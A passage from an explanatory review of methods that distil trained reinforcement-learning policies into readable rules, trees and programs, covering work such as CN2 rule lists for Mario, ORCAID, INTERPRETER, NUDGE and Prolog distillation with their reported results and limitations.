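This captures the general route but sends some agents straight through the mud. The mud affects so few cells that ignoring it costs little in the score. Coppens and colleagues therefore add a refinement phase, which splits a rule where it disagrees with the teacher. On the grid, it replaced the first rule with six more specific ones:

```
1. IF x ≤ 18:
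     1.1  if y = 10 and x is 8 or 9    up
     1.2  if x ≥ 10                    right
     1.3  if x ≤ 8                     right
     1.4  if y = 11                    up
     1.5  if y = 9                     down
     1.6  otherwise                    right
2. IF x = 19:                          up
```

The refined list is harder to read than its length suggests. Rule 1.5 seems to send the agent down anywhere in row 9, but rules 1.2 and 1.3 have already dealt with every column except x = 9, so it applies to a single cell. Rules 1.4 and 1.6 are also limited to that column. The same policy fits into five rules:

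```
1. IF y = 10 AND x is 8 or 9 THEN up
2. IF x = 9 AND y = 11 THEN up
3. IF x = 9 AND y = 9 THEN down
4. IF x ≤ 18 THEN right
5. OTHERWISE up
```

The refined policy is slightly short of optimal, although Coppens and colleagues describe it as optimal. An agent that starts in row 9 to the left of the mud walks right until x = 9, steps down, and passes below the mud. If it moved up to row 11 before reaching the mud, it could follow the other rules past the mud and arrive two steps sooner. The loss affects nine starting cells and is small compared with the penalty for walking through mud.

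### Ten rules for Mario

Coppens and colleagues tested the full method on a modified level of a Mario game built for AI research. The agent earns reward for red coins and loses it for green and blue ones. At each step, it presses one of five buttons or none. It sees a 10-by-10 grid centred on Mario, in which each square is empty or contains a particular kind of block, coin or enemy. The network receives this view as zeros and ones, but the rule learner receives the names of the objects, so the conditions in its rules can refer to bricks and red coins.

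After training the agent on the one level, Coppens and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and turned the action probabilities into sets of acceptable actions. They ran set-valued CN2 with a beam width of 10, at most five conditions per rule, and at least 20 examples covered by each rule. They tried several versions and published the one they found easiest to interpret, which uses only the upper right quarter of the view and has no conditions of the form "is not". It has ten rules, in which the number pairs identify squares relative to Mario:

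| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5), (0, 5) and (0, 1) are empty | Jump |
| 2 | (1, 5) is brick and (1, 0) is a red coin | Right |
| 3 | (1, 5) is brick and (2, 4) is a red coin | Right |
| 4 | (4, 2) and (0, 4) are empty | Jump |
| 5 | (4, 5) and (3, 3) are empty | Jump |
| 6 | (3, 5) is brick | Jump |
| 7 | (2, 2) is brick | Jump |
| 8 | (0, 2) and (0, 1) are empty | Right |
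| 9 | (0, 5) is empty | Jump |
| 10 | Otherwise | Jump |

Some of these rules are easy to understand, such as rule 2, which Coppens and colleagues read as a tendency to move right when there is a red coin in front of Mario. Others are harder to explain, and it isn't clear why a brick at (2, 2) should matter. Rule 9 has no effect, because rule 10 would make Mario jump anyway. The coordinates are also confusing. The reading of rule 2 treats (1, 0) as the square in front of Mario, so the first number should count squares to the right. But Coppens and colleagues later suggest replacing (0, 4) with "right of Mario", which works only if the second number counts squares to the right.

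Seven of the ten rules make Mario jump, so an agent following them doesn't finish the level. Jumping is most often the best action, so a learner can match most of the teacher's decisions while missing the less frequent moves that get Mario to the end. Scoring rules by WRA may make this worse, since Todorovski and colleagues found that it favours rules for the most common class, which can more easily cover many examples. The tolerance for near-ties doesn't seem to be the cause. When Coppens and colleagues accepted only the teacher's top action in each state, the list became longer and performed just as poorly.

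### What refinement recovers, and what it costs

To refine the Mario rules, Coppens and colleagues let the teacher play another episode. At every step, they checked which rule applied and whether its action matched the teacher's. If the actions differed, they stored the state and the teacher's action in a training set for that rule. To balance the set, they added some examples the rule had classified correctly. They then ran CN2 again, starting from the rule's existing conditions. They placed the new rules directly before the original rule, which stayed in the list for the remaining cases.

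Rule 4 makes Mario jump when two particular squares are empty. One of its refinements is:

```
IF (4, 2), (0, 4) and (0, 3) are empty
   AND (2, 5) is not brick
   AND (1, 2) is not a red coin
   AND (1, 2) is not a blue coin
   AND (1, 2) is not an impassable border
THEN right
```

This rule sometimes makes Mario move right where rule 4 alone would make him jump, and Coppens and colleagues credit it with helping him finish the level. It has seven conditions, while rule 4 has two. Three of the seven only rule out three of the 24 possible contents of one square, so a reader learns little about what the square contains or why it matters.

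The refined list and the network then played 50 episodes each. Their total rewards overlapped heavily on a chart running from 0 to 1,000, where a bad agent scores about 100, and Coppens and colleagues conclude that the two perform equally well. The result shows that rules extracted this way can control the agent on the level where it trained, but only one agent and one level were tested. Coppens and colleagues don't report the total reward for the original ten rules, so readers can't tell how much the refinement helped. They also don't give the number of refined rules, saying only that there are "a lot of extra rules".

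The longer list is organized as a hierarchy, with the ten original rules as an overview and the refinements underneath. This helps readers navigate the list, but the overview describes a policy that can't finish the level, and the refinements that fix it are the hardest part to read.

Refinement takes its new examples from the rules' disagreements with the teacher, regardless of how much each disagreement lowers the return. The return only helps decide whether to keep refining, although Coppens and colleagues say that performance drives the process. Unlike DAgger, refinement uses only the teacher's runs, so it has no examples of how to recover from the rules' own mistakes. The refined rules still did well on this level, possibly because they stayed close to the teacher's usual path.

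### Other rule learners

Coppens and colleagues say CN2 could be replaced by any rule learner that can handle several acceptable actions. Other researchers have extracted rules with different algorithms. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022) fits a separate set of conditions to each action of a trained deep Q-network. The network's input was an image of a grid, but the rules describe only a block of six cells in front of the agent. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses the RIPPER algorithm to learn rules for actions to avoid as well as actions to take. In Pac-Man, one of its rules moves the character north if there is a pellet to the north, a particular ghost to the west, and no wall in either direction. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), Garrido-Merchán tested a learner of first-order clauses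 against a reimplementation of the method of Coppens and colleagues.

All of these methods depend on which states the recordings contain. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) argues that in complex environments an agent may rarely act near its decision boundaries, where a small change in the state would change the action. The recordings then contain little information about where the boundaries lie. Suppose a driving agent changes lanes when the car ahead is less than six seconds away, but the recordings contain only gaps of two and twenty seconds. A learner could put the threshold anywhere in between without misclassifying any recorded decision. The paper's method generates altered states close to the boundaries and fits a decision tree to them. Under one of the resulting rules, the agent steers right when the times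 to collision on the left, ahead and on the right are below 7.34, 5.96 and 9.64. Those thresholds should be more precise, but the altered states give less information about what the agent usually does.

### A transformer as the distiller

CN2 has to search again for each new policy. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer receives 64 examples of what an agent perceived and did, and outputs a formula for choosing the action. The agents are creatures looking for grass in a simulated world, each controlled by a small neural network. These networks come from simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning, but the procedure is the same for both because the transformer uses only the networks' inputs and outputs.

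Training the transformer doesn't require teachers. Wang and colleagues generated 450,100 random formulas of up to 30 symbols from a language designed for this simulation. The language includes constants, mathematical operators and the creature's eleven inputs, such as nearby grass, energy and age. They ran each formula on random inputs and trained the transformer to reconstruct the formula from the results. Finding a suitable design for the transformer and training it took about 28 hours on one GPU.

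They then used the transformer on 243 evolved creatures. They measured fidelity as distillation accuracy, the share of inputs for which the formula and the network choose the same action. On 512 random held-out inputs per creature, the transformer had a higher average accuracy than a genetic algorithm that searched for 45 minutes per policy. The transformer took 0.63 seconds with a beam width of one and 4.08 seconds with a width of five.

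In a preliminary experiment, it produced this formula for one long-lived creature:

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

Argmax returns the position of the largest value in the brackets, and the four positions stand for left, up, right and down. The creature therefore goes left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, unless its age (scaled to between 0 and 1) is greater than all three grass amounts, in which case it goes down. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 random inputs. Wang and colleagues consider such formulas easier to read than even a decision tree with five splits, which a person has to trace path by path.

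The formula is short and its fidelity is high, but random inputs differ from the ones a creature meets in its life. For example, random inputs are equally likely to describe a young creature or an old one at any moment, whereas a creature in the simulation ages steadily. The accuracy also doesn't measure how well a creature would survive if the formula controlled it. Wang and colleagues used the formulas to retrain the creatures' networks, but the retraining had no clear effect on the population in their larger simulation.

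The choice of creatures may also have made the task easier. Wang and colleagues selected the 243 from more than five million, keeping only those that chose the action with the greatest energy gain at least 75% of the time. Their language can express "go where there is most grass" in six symbols, so this selection favoured policies that the language describes well.

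## How can rules describe continuous control?

The rules so far all select from a short list of actions, such as left, right or jump. Motors and steering wheels take a number instead. A network that balances a pole on a cart can push the cart with any force from −3 to 3, so forces of 1.27 and 1.28 are different actions.

A student almost never outputs exactly the same number as its teacher, so researchers usually measure fidelity by the mean squared error, the average of (student(s) − teacher(s))² over a set of states, rather than by counting the states where the two agree. VIPER doesn't apply in its original form, because it requires finding the worst action in a finite list. Ordinary trees still work, but each leaf holds one constant, usually the average of the teacher's actions there. If the teacher balances a pole by pushing harder the further it leans, the tree has to approximate that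 slope with steps, one leaf per step.

The other difficulty is that good controllers often react to several features at once. A pole that leans right but is quickly swinging back may need no push, so neither its angle nor its angular velocity alone determines the right action. This difficulty arises even when the actions are discrete choices.

### A slanted boundary made of steps

Suppose the state has two features, x and y, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network moves left whenever y is greater than x. On a map of the states, the boundary between left and right is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A test on one feature can only cut the map along a vertical or horizontal line. With each feature cut into ten equal intervals, the rules have to follow the diagonal as a staircase:

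```
1.  IF x ≤ 0.1 AND y > 0.1 THEN left
2.  IF x ≤ 0.2 AND y > 0.2 THEN left
    ...
9.  IF x ≤ 0.9 AND y > 0.9 THEN left
10. OTHERWISE right
```

These rules are wrong only in the ten small squares on the diagonal. Half of each square should be "left", but the list makes the whole square "right", so the error is 10 × 1/2 × 1/100, or 5% of all states. With 100 intervals, the error falls to 0.5%, but the list grows to 100 rules. An oblique split, which tests a weighted sum of several features, gives the boundary exactly:

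```
IF y − x > 0 THEN left, OTHERWISE right
```

Garrido-Merchán proves a general version of this. Let the resolution B be the number of intervals per feature. Under some conditions on the boundary and on how the states the network visits are spread, the share of states where the best list of single-feature rules disagrees with the network falls in proportion to 1/B. This is because the list can go wrong only in the grid cells that the boundary crosses, which form a band whose thickness shrinks as 1/B. For a flat, slanted boundary and evenly spread states, no such list can improve on this rate.

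However, the band contains many cells. A boundary has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, so it crosses on the order of B^(d−1) cells. For B = 10, that is about 10 cells with two features and about 100,000 with six, ignoring constant factors. Halving the error means doubling B, which doubles the number of cells with two features and multiplies it by 32 with six. In a numerical check with two, three and four features, the number of cells grew as B to the power 1.00, 2.01 and 2.91, close to the predicted 1, 2 and 3.

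Garrido-Merchán presents this as a lower bound on the number of rules, but the proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many cells. If a slanted boundary depends on only two of the six features, the rules can ignore the other four, and ten rules are enough, as in the example. The figure of 100,000 is at most a guide for slanted boundaries that depend on all six.

The rule lists in the same paper's experiments were far shorter. Acrobot has six features, yet a list of about twelve rules scored an average of −87.2, compared with −84.3 for the network. Lunar lander, which has eight features, was harder. A list of about 300 rules, trained with DAgger at B = 12, averaged 155, compared with 221 for the network. Both tasks have a few fixed actions, so the slanted boundaries were the only difficulty.

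### When a smooth controller becomes a switch

A person who knows the task can supply the slant by hand. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, did this for a pole on a cart with forces from −3 to 3. They gave the tree an extra feature called pole urgency:

urgency = θ + K × ω

Here θ is the pole's angle, ω is its angular velocity and K is a constant. A threshold on urgency is a slanted line on a plot of angle and angular velocity. The formula comes from a classical type of controller that reacts to an error and to how fast the error is changing. Al-Tamari and Kadour also added noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the data would include examples of the network recovering when the pole nearly falls.

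The resulting tree needs at most seven tests per decision. It kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, matching the network's perfect return. But the network held the pole almost still with small, smooth pushes, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, and the pole rocked between two positions on either side of vertical. Engineers call this rapid switching bang-bang control, and it wears out the parts of a real machine.

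The return doesn't measure how often the controller switches between forces, because the task gives one point for every step the pole stays up, regardless of how hard or how often the controller pushes. A squared error averaged over recorded states doesn't directly measure switching either, so someone has to look at the sequence of forces a distilled controller produces before it runs a real motor.

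The switching that Al-Tamari and Kadour consider inherent to decision trees results more specifically from constant leaves. A tree with seven tests per path has at most 128 leaves, so it can output at most 128 different forces and has to jump between them. If each leaf holds a formula instead, the force can change smoothly within a leaf's region, although it may still jump at the border.

### Programs built from small controllers

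Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, had already put formulas in the branches. They searched for short programs that set the steering and acceleration of a simulated car in the racing game TORCS. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that defines which programs the search may consider. Their sketch allowed if-then-else branches whose conditions could test weighted sums of sensor readings, so the splits could be oblique. Each branch held a PID controller, a standard engineering formula that adds three weighted terms: the current gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading.

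Searching for the fastest program directly works badly because a tiny change can turn a good lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a network first and used it to guide the search:

1. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Find several programs that imitate the record, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. As in DAgger, let the current program drive and add the readings it encounters to the record.
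4. Try programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 was essential. Without it, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race on either of two tracks. Searching without the sketch failed in the same way. These are the average lap times of the other drivers:

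| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program, guided by the network | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| The same without if-then branches | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program, found without the network | 2:07 | none in 12 hours |

One short acceleration program uses a PID controller to hold the engine speed near a target, which is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. It reads only two of the 29 sensors. On the easier track, removing the branches adds only 0.04 seconds a lap.

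Unlike the pendulum tree, the programs steered more gently than the network. The standard deviation of their steering actions was 0.13 on the easier track, against 0.60 for the network, and 0.25 against 0.90 on the harder one. This measures how widely the steering varied, not how often it switched. The programs also drove more slowly, but on four tracks that neither had trained on, they finished every race, while the networks crashed in every one. Verma and colleagues credit the sketch, which limits the search to well-behaved controllers. The sketch also required someone to know beforehand that PID controllers suit the task.

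### Oblique programs that people can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduces INTERPRETER, which needs no sketch. The method includes the difference between every pair of features as an extra feature, then fits an ordinary tree with CART. A threshold on a difference is an oblique split with weights of 1 and −1. Many of these differences are easy to understand. For example, the ball's height minus the paddle's height shows whether the paddle is too low.

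The number of pairwise differences grows quickly with the number of features. The submarine game Seaquest has 172 features and 14,706 differences, and fitting the trees ran out of memory. INTERPRETER therefore first removes features that never change, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 differences. It finally converts the tree into a Python program of nested if-else statements and merges redundant branches.

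On Atari games, the differences were crucial. Trees that tested only single features never came close to the network, even when large, while programs with 64 nodes matched or beat it on six of eight games. In continuous control, INTERPRETER matched the network on two of four simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the swimmer, but failed on the hopper and the walker. These last two can fall over, which ends the episode, so a small error in force probably reduces their scores more.

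The difference between two features isn't always meaningful. In a farming simulator, Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's policy, which applies fixed amounts of fertilizer on certain days after planting, into a program. The program reproduced every decision, and an agricultural expert confirmed that the features it uses make sense. But it first tests whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. Subtracting days from nitrogen has no physical meaning, and a reader would struggle to see that the policy follows a fixed schedule.

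The researchers edited three of the game programs by hand:

- **Seaquest:** The game's instructions tell players to rescue divers, but the reward doesn't encourage the agent to bring them to the surface. One added line at the start of the program sends the submarine up when it has collected a diver. The share of runs in which it saved at least one rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.
- **Pong:** The program partly tracked the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two almost always move together. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's made no difference in the normal game, and it prevented a drop in performance when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.
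- **Tennis:** One program couldn't match the network. The researchers extracted two programs of 32 nodes, one for each side of the net, and added a test that chooses between them. Together they outperformed a single program with 64 nodes.

The Pong edit is the best evidence that people can use the extracted rules, since someone had to find the faulty test before replacing it. The Seaquest edit is weaker evidence, because a programmer could add the same line before a neural network without understanding either policy.

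### ORCAID

INTERPRETER still puts constant actions in the leaves, and its slants always have equal and opposite weights. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, remove both restrictions. Their method works like this:

1. **Collect states.** Run the network and group the states it visits into clusters. Pick cluster centres at random, add a little noise to each, and record the network's action there. The clusters stop heavily visited regions from dominating the data, and the noise covers states just off the network's usual path.
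2. **Search for a split.** Draw many flat boundaries, each through a few randomly chosen states. For each boundary, fit a linear formula to the actions on either side and compute the combined squared error. Take the best boundary and, if its error is still too large, adjust its weights with an evolutionary search. Split the data there and repeat on both sides.
3. **Simplify the leaves.** Each leaf has one linear formula for each number the policy outputs. Remove every feature whose weight is tiny or whose removal barely increases the error.
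4. **Merge regions.** If one formula fits two neighbouring regions nearly as well as two formulas do, combine them. Then simplify the conditions that define the merged region.
5. **Correct the rules.** Run DAgger, but add only the states where the rules' actions differ greatly from the network's. Stop when the return no longer improves or no large differences remain.

For a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright, one result was a set of four rules based on three oblique tests:

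```
A:  0.24y + 0.97v ≥ 0.60
B:  0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89v ≥ 0.87
C:  0.30x − 0.39y − 0.87v ≤ −0.33

1. IF A AND B          THEN torque = −4.94x − 4.66y + 6.07
2. IF A AND NOT B      THEN torque = −1.11x − 1.04y − 1.41v + 3.47
3. IF NOT A AND C      THEN torque = 2.54x − 1.05y − 1.55
4. IF NOT A AND NOT C  THEN torque = 2.74x + 3.20y − 2.80
```

Here x and y give the position of the pendulum's free end and v its angular velocity, all scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary tree for the same task took more than 200 lines. The four rules are much shorter, but following them takes a fair amount of arithmetic, and the scaling hides the physical units.

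Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the number of parameters as a stand-in for readability. They count the weights in the tests, the tests in the rules and the numbers in the formulas, which gives 8 + 8 + 13 = 29 for the pendulum rules above. They compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and with Cubist, a rule learner that has linear formulas but tests only one feature at a time. All the methods used DAgger. Each cell lists ORCAID, the tree and Cubist in that order, averaged over nine runs:

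| Task | Return, % of network's | Squared error, thousandths | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98 / 99 / 97 | 17 / 20 / 22 | 24 / 185 / 49 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 93 / 95 | 24 / 37 / 21 | 59 / 1,625 / 250 |
| Lunar lander | 90 / 39 / 88 | 71 / 102 / 64 | 316 / 4,099 / 1,161 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84 / 85 / 82 | 15 / 7 / 8 | 19 / 848 / 27 |
| Double pendulum | 103 / 5 / 69 | 12 / 42 / 12 | 146 / 4,147 / 1,595 |
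| Reacher (robot arm) | 80 / 56 / 81 | 3 / 7 / 2 | 457 / 3,328 / 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 95 / 101 | 59 / 58 / 36 | 62 / 2,384 / 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89 / 17 / 86 | 51 / 56 / 46 | 720 / 4,238 / 850 |
| Half-cheetah | 78 / 47 / 85 | 51 / 72 / 42 | 3,215 / 6,032 / 7,500 |

ORCAID earns far higher returns than the ordinary trees on five tasks and comes within five percentage points of them on the other four, always with fewer parameters. On the double pendulum, the tree earns 5% of the network's return with over 4,000 parameters, while ORCAID matches the network with 146.

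The comparison with Cubist is closer. Cubist has lower error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks and ties on an eighth, although Lopez-Miguel and colleagues conclude that ORCAID represents the network accurately. ORCAID's models are smaller on all nine, but the size of the gap depends partly on which model represents each method. For the swimmer, the table lists a Cubist model with 2,761 parameters, but the smallest Cubist model tested earned 95% of the network's return with about 200, while ORCAID needed 460 to reach 95%. Oblique tests therefore don't always save parameters when both methods use linear formulas. RuleFit, which combines rules into one overall linear formula, was smaller than ORCAID on six tasks but earned a lower return on all six.

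Error also does not reliably predict return in these results. ORCAID and Cubist have the same error on the double pendulum, but ORCAID's return is 103% of the network's and Cubist's is 69%. On the inverted pendulum, ORCAID's error is twice the tree's, but their returns are nearly equal.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. With constant leaves, a pendulum tree two tests deep reached 65% of the network's return instead of 88%. Without the DAgger loop, the return from the swimmer's rules fell from 90% to 72% of the network's, while the pendulum's return didn't change. Merging regions barely affected the return, but it made the swimmer's rules about a fifth smaller.

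### Using the rules to improve the network

Many control tasks are symmetric, so what works on one side should also work on the other. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used this symmetry to look for weaknesses in the networks. They took an ORCAID rule, mirrored its conditions by flipping the sign of one or more weights, and let the mirrored rule override the network wherever it applied. If the return rose significantly, the network's actions in those states had been poor.

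In one swimmer model, a single oblique test separates states where the body is folded from states where it is stretched out. The researchers interpret these as the power stroke and the recovery, respectively. Mirroring the angle of one joint gives a second kind of folded state, where the same formula should also produce thrust. If enforcing this rule raises the return, a developer can keep it on top of the network or retrain the network with examples that follow it.

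In one series of tests, the researchers started with the smallest rule sets and tried larger ones only if those produced no gain. The best gains in that series were 2.5% for the swimmer, 5.8% for the hopper, 8.2% for the lunar lander and 18% for the inverted pendulum. In a separate test with one fixed rule-set size per task, the gain for the swimmer was 4.2%. The method produced no gain on the robot arm. Some of the gains came from models with only two regions, so the rules didn't need to copy the network closely to be useful. Ordinary trees also worked, and their best gain on the hopper in the series was larger, at 9.1%. ORCAID mirrors the conditions but leaves the action formula unchanged, while a truly symmetric task usually requires mirroring the action too, so a gain doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the symmetry.

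### Regions around example states

Slanted borders can also be produced without searching for oblique tests, by choosing a set of example states and assigning every other state to the nearest one. This divides the states into regions called Voronoi cells, and the border between two neighbouring cells is flat and lies halfway between their example states. Each cell can then have its own linear formula, which gives rules such as "if the state is most like example 3, use formula 3".

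ORCAID's first step groups states in this way, but only to balance the data. Using the cells as the final regions would make the conditions easier to picture, because they would refer to example states instead of weighted sums. In the pendulum task, four centres with three coordinates each take 12 numbers, about as many as the 11 weights and thresholds in ORCAID's three tests.

The drawback is that distance normally depends on every feature, so a condition can't leave out irrelevant ones the way test A leaves out x. Distances also depend on how the features are scaled, so measuring velocity in different units without rescaling it moves the borders and may give some states a different formula.

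## How can a trained network yield rules about objects and relations?

Most rules extracted so far are propositional. A learner can find a first-order rule, such as "jump if an enemy is close", only if its data already represent enemies and closeness. The network's decisions don't provide these concepts, since they show only which action it selects in each state.

### Objects, predicates and tests

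Before the search for rules begins, someone has to supply a language for them: a list of the objects in each state, a set of predicates, and a test for whether each predicate holds for given objects.

Delfosse and colleagues use a platform game called GetOut, where the agent must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding a moving enemy. They get each object's type and position directly from the game. The six predicates express an object's type, whether two objects are close together, whether one is to the left or right of the other, and whether the agent has the key or lacks it. The closeness predicate converts the distance between two objects into a probability. A state is then represented as a list of facts with probabilities, such as 0.8 that object 1 is the agent, 0.6 that object 2 is an enemy, and 0.3 that they are close.

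The vocabulary limits what the rules can express. The network in GetOut also receives the enemy's velocity, but no rule can use it because no predicate refers to it. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a sufficiently expressive vocabulary to approximate a network.

### Growing rules with the network as a guide

Their method is called NUDGE, short for Neurally Guided Differentiable Logic Policies. It uses a trained network to pick out promising rules, then trains the weights of those rules on reward. The search runs separately for each action:

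1. Start with a general rule that names only the types of object involved, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy".
2. Create new rules by adding one condition from the vocabulary, in every permitted way.
3. Score each new rule by its agreement with the network on recorded states.
4. Keep the k best rules and extend them in the same way.
5. After a set number of rounds, return all the rules selected along the way as candidates.

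Like CN2, this is a beam search, but NUDGE doesn't remove the states that a rule covers. The score of a rule R is

score(R) = (1 / N) × Σₛ π_T(s) · π_R(s)

The sum runs over the recorded states. π_T(s) lists the probabilities that the teacher gives to the actions in state s, and π_R(s) lists the probabilities from a policy whose only rule is R. The dot product multiplies the two probabilities of each action and adds the results, so it is large when both policies give high probability to the same action. N measures how often the conditions of R hold in the recorded states, weighting each case by the product of its conditions' probabilities.

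Suppose an enemy is present in all of 100 recorded states and close in 10 of them. The network jumps with probability 0.9 when the enemy is close and 0.1 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the one-rule policy jump with certainty when its rule applies and add nothing to the sum when it doesn't:

| Rule | N | Sum of agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump if there is an enemy | 100 | 18 | 0.18 |
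| Jump if an enemy is close | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

Without N, the vaguer rule would score higher, 18 to 9. Delfosse and colleagues include N to prevent this, but their formula can overcorrect. Their one-rule policy still gives every action some probability when the rule doesn't apply, so those states add to the sum but not to N. A rule that applied in only one of the 100 states would therefore outscore both rules above, even if the network rarely jumped in that state.

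### Training the weights on reward

After the search, NUDGE gives the candidate rules random weights and lets the weighted rules play the game. To choose an action, it multiplies the probabilities of each rule's conditions, applies the weights, and combines the results for rules that recommend the same action. Every step is differentiable, which means that small changes in the weights change the action probabilities smoothly, so gradient methods can train them. After each step of play, the update is

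W ← W + δ ∇ log π(a | s), with δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and a second neural network, the critic, estimates V. The quantity δ estimates the advantage of the action just taken. The update strengthens the rules that favoured the action if δ is positive and weakens them if δ is negative.

In GetOut, this process reduced ten candidate rules to five useful ones. One of them is:

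```
0.574   jump(agent)  :-  type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy), closeby(O1, O2)
```

The number in front is the rule's weight. The other four rules move the agent left or right, towards the door if it has the key and towards the key if it doesn't.

The teacher isn't used in this last stage, so the rules can diverge from its behaviour when that earns more reward. NUDGE is only partly a distillation method, because the network influences which rules are available but the finished policy needn't describe how the network plays.

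The weights also make the policy harder to read than the rules alone. Delfosse and colleagues set every rule's weight to 1 in their trained agents. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, the average return dropped from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play. A reader therefore needs the weights as well as the rules to predict what the agent does when several rules apply.

In another game, 3Fishes, the agent is a fish that has to eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one. Two of the published rules apply under identical conditions, when a bigger fish is on the agent's left, but one moves the agent down "to dodge" and the other moves it up "to eat". The researchers added these labels by hand for clarity, and the second contradicts its rule's condition.

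### What the guidance adds

To test whether the network helps, Delfosse and colleagues ran a version of NUDGE that accepts every generated rule without consulting the network, and trained its weights on reward in the same way. This version did worse than NUDGE and an ordinary neural agent in all three games. It had 30 rules in 3Fishes and 40 in Loot, whereas NUDGE with k = 1 had 6 and 8. Both had five rules in GetOut, so the difference there came from which rules they had. The result supports using a network to choose the rules, at least when the alternative is to accept them all.

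They then changed the games and tested the agents without further training. These are the average returns:

| Changed game | Random play | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut+ (larger world, five enemies) | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot-C (different chest colours) | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| 3Fishes-C (eat green fish, dodge red ones) | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |

GetOut+ is the most convincing test because the rules were unchanged. A rule about "an enemy" applies to each of the five enemies, while the neural agent does little better than random play. The neural agent also received descriptions of the objects instead of pixels, so poor vision doesn't explain its failure. For 3Fishes-C, the researchers replaced the predicate for "bigger" with one for "same colour" and gave the neural agent no comparable help, so that result instead shows that a person can adapt the rules easily.

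NUDGE also beat a deep Q-network in the Atari game Asterix and matched it in Freeway. An expert supplied the rules, so these results are little evidence of how well rules can be extracted from a trained network. They show only that a policy using weighted logical rules can play these games well.

### Distilling a network into a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán's method stays closer to distillation at first, then departs from the teacher in a separate stage. It produces a program in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical clauses. The main test is a small grid with two rooms. The agent must pick up a key in the left room, open a locked door in the wall, and reach a goal in the right room. It can move in four directions, pick up the key, or toggle the door. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, and reaching the goal adds 1.

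The positions of the agent, key, door and goal vary, which gives 16,944 reachable states. That is few enough to compute the frozen network's most probable action in every one. DAgger is unnecessary because the teacher has labelled every state the student can reach.

The next stage builds an ordered list of clauses in the manner of FOIL, an algorithm Ross Quinlan developed in 1990. Like CN2, it builds one clause at a time and sets aside the states that each clause covers. Garrido-Merchán allows up to three added conditions per clause and scores each version of a clause by coverage and precision, giving more weight to states that the teacher visits often.

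FOIL differs from CN2 mainly in that its conditions can contain variables. In the clause "move in direction D if D leads to the key", the condition determines the value of D that the action uses. This one clause replaces separate rules for up, down, left and right, and it works wherever the key is.

Here is one finished program, with the predicates renamed for readability:

```
1. move(D)   :-  path_to(goal, D)
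2. pick_up   :-  on_key, not door_open, not in_goal_room
3. move(D)   :-  path_to(key, D)
4. toggle    :-  next_to_door, carrying_key
5. move(D)   :-  path_to(door, D), carrying_key
6. pick_up   :-  not next_to_door
7. move(up)
8. move(right)
```

The strategy is easy to follow. Clause 1 can send the agent to the goal only once the door is open, because no path exists before then, so the agent has to deal with the key first. Clause 8 has no effect, because clause 7 applies whenever the earlier clauses don't.

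The program relies heavily on path_to, a predicate that searches the grid for a shortest route around the walls and the locked door for every move. The extracted clauses determine where to go next, but Garrido-Merchán wrote path_to by hand, so the method for getting there doesn't come from the network's decisions. The full program is 133 lines long.

### Editing the program for a higher return

The last stage adds, reorders or removes clauses and keeps a change only if it raises the return by at least a fixed amount τ. The program's return is exact, because the rules of the game are known. Each state's value satisfies

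V(s) = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the program's action and s′ is the state it leads to. With γ = 0.99, this gives 16,944 linear equations in as many unknowns. Solving them gives the value of every state, and the average over the starting states is the return. No accepted edit can owe its success to a lucky test run.

The editing must also end after at most (J_max − J₀)/τ accepted edits, where J₀ is the program's starting return and J_max is the best possible return. When it ends, no available single edit would raise the return by τ, although a combination of edits still might.

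Garrido-Merchán trained fifteen networks until their most probable actions solved the task at least 95% of the time, and stopped fifteen others early. These are approximate average returns, worked out from the reported differences:

| Policy | Fully trained networks | Networks stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Network, choosing at random by its probabilities | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Network, always taking its most probable action | 0.74 | 0.24 |
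| Extracted program | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Program after editing | 0.81 | 0.81 |

All fifteen programs from fully trained networks reached the best possible return, 0.8122, with six clauses and needed no editing. They did better than the networks they copied because a short general clause also covers states where the network makes an isolated mistake, and it replaces that mistake with the usual action.

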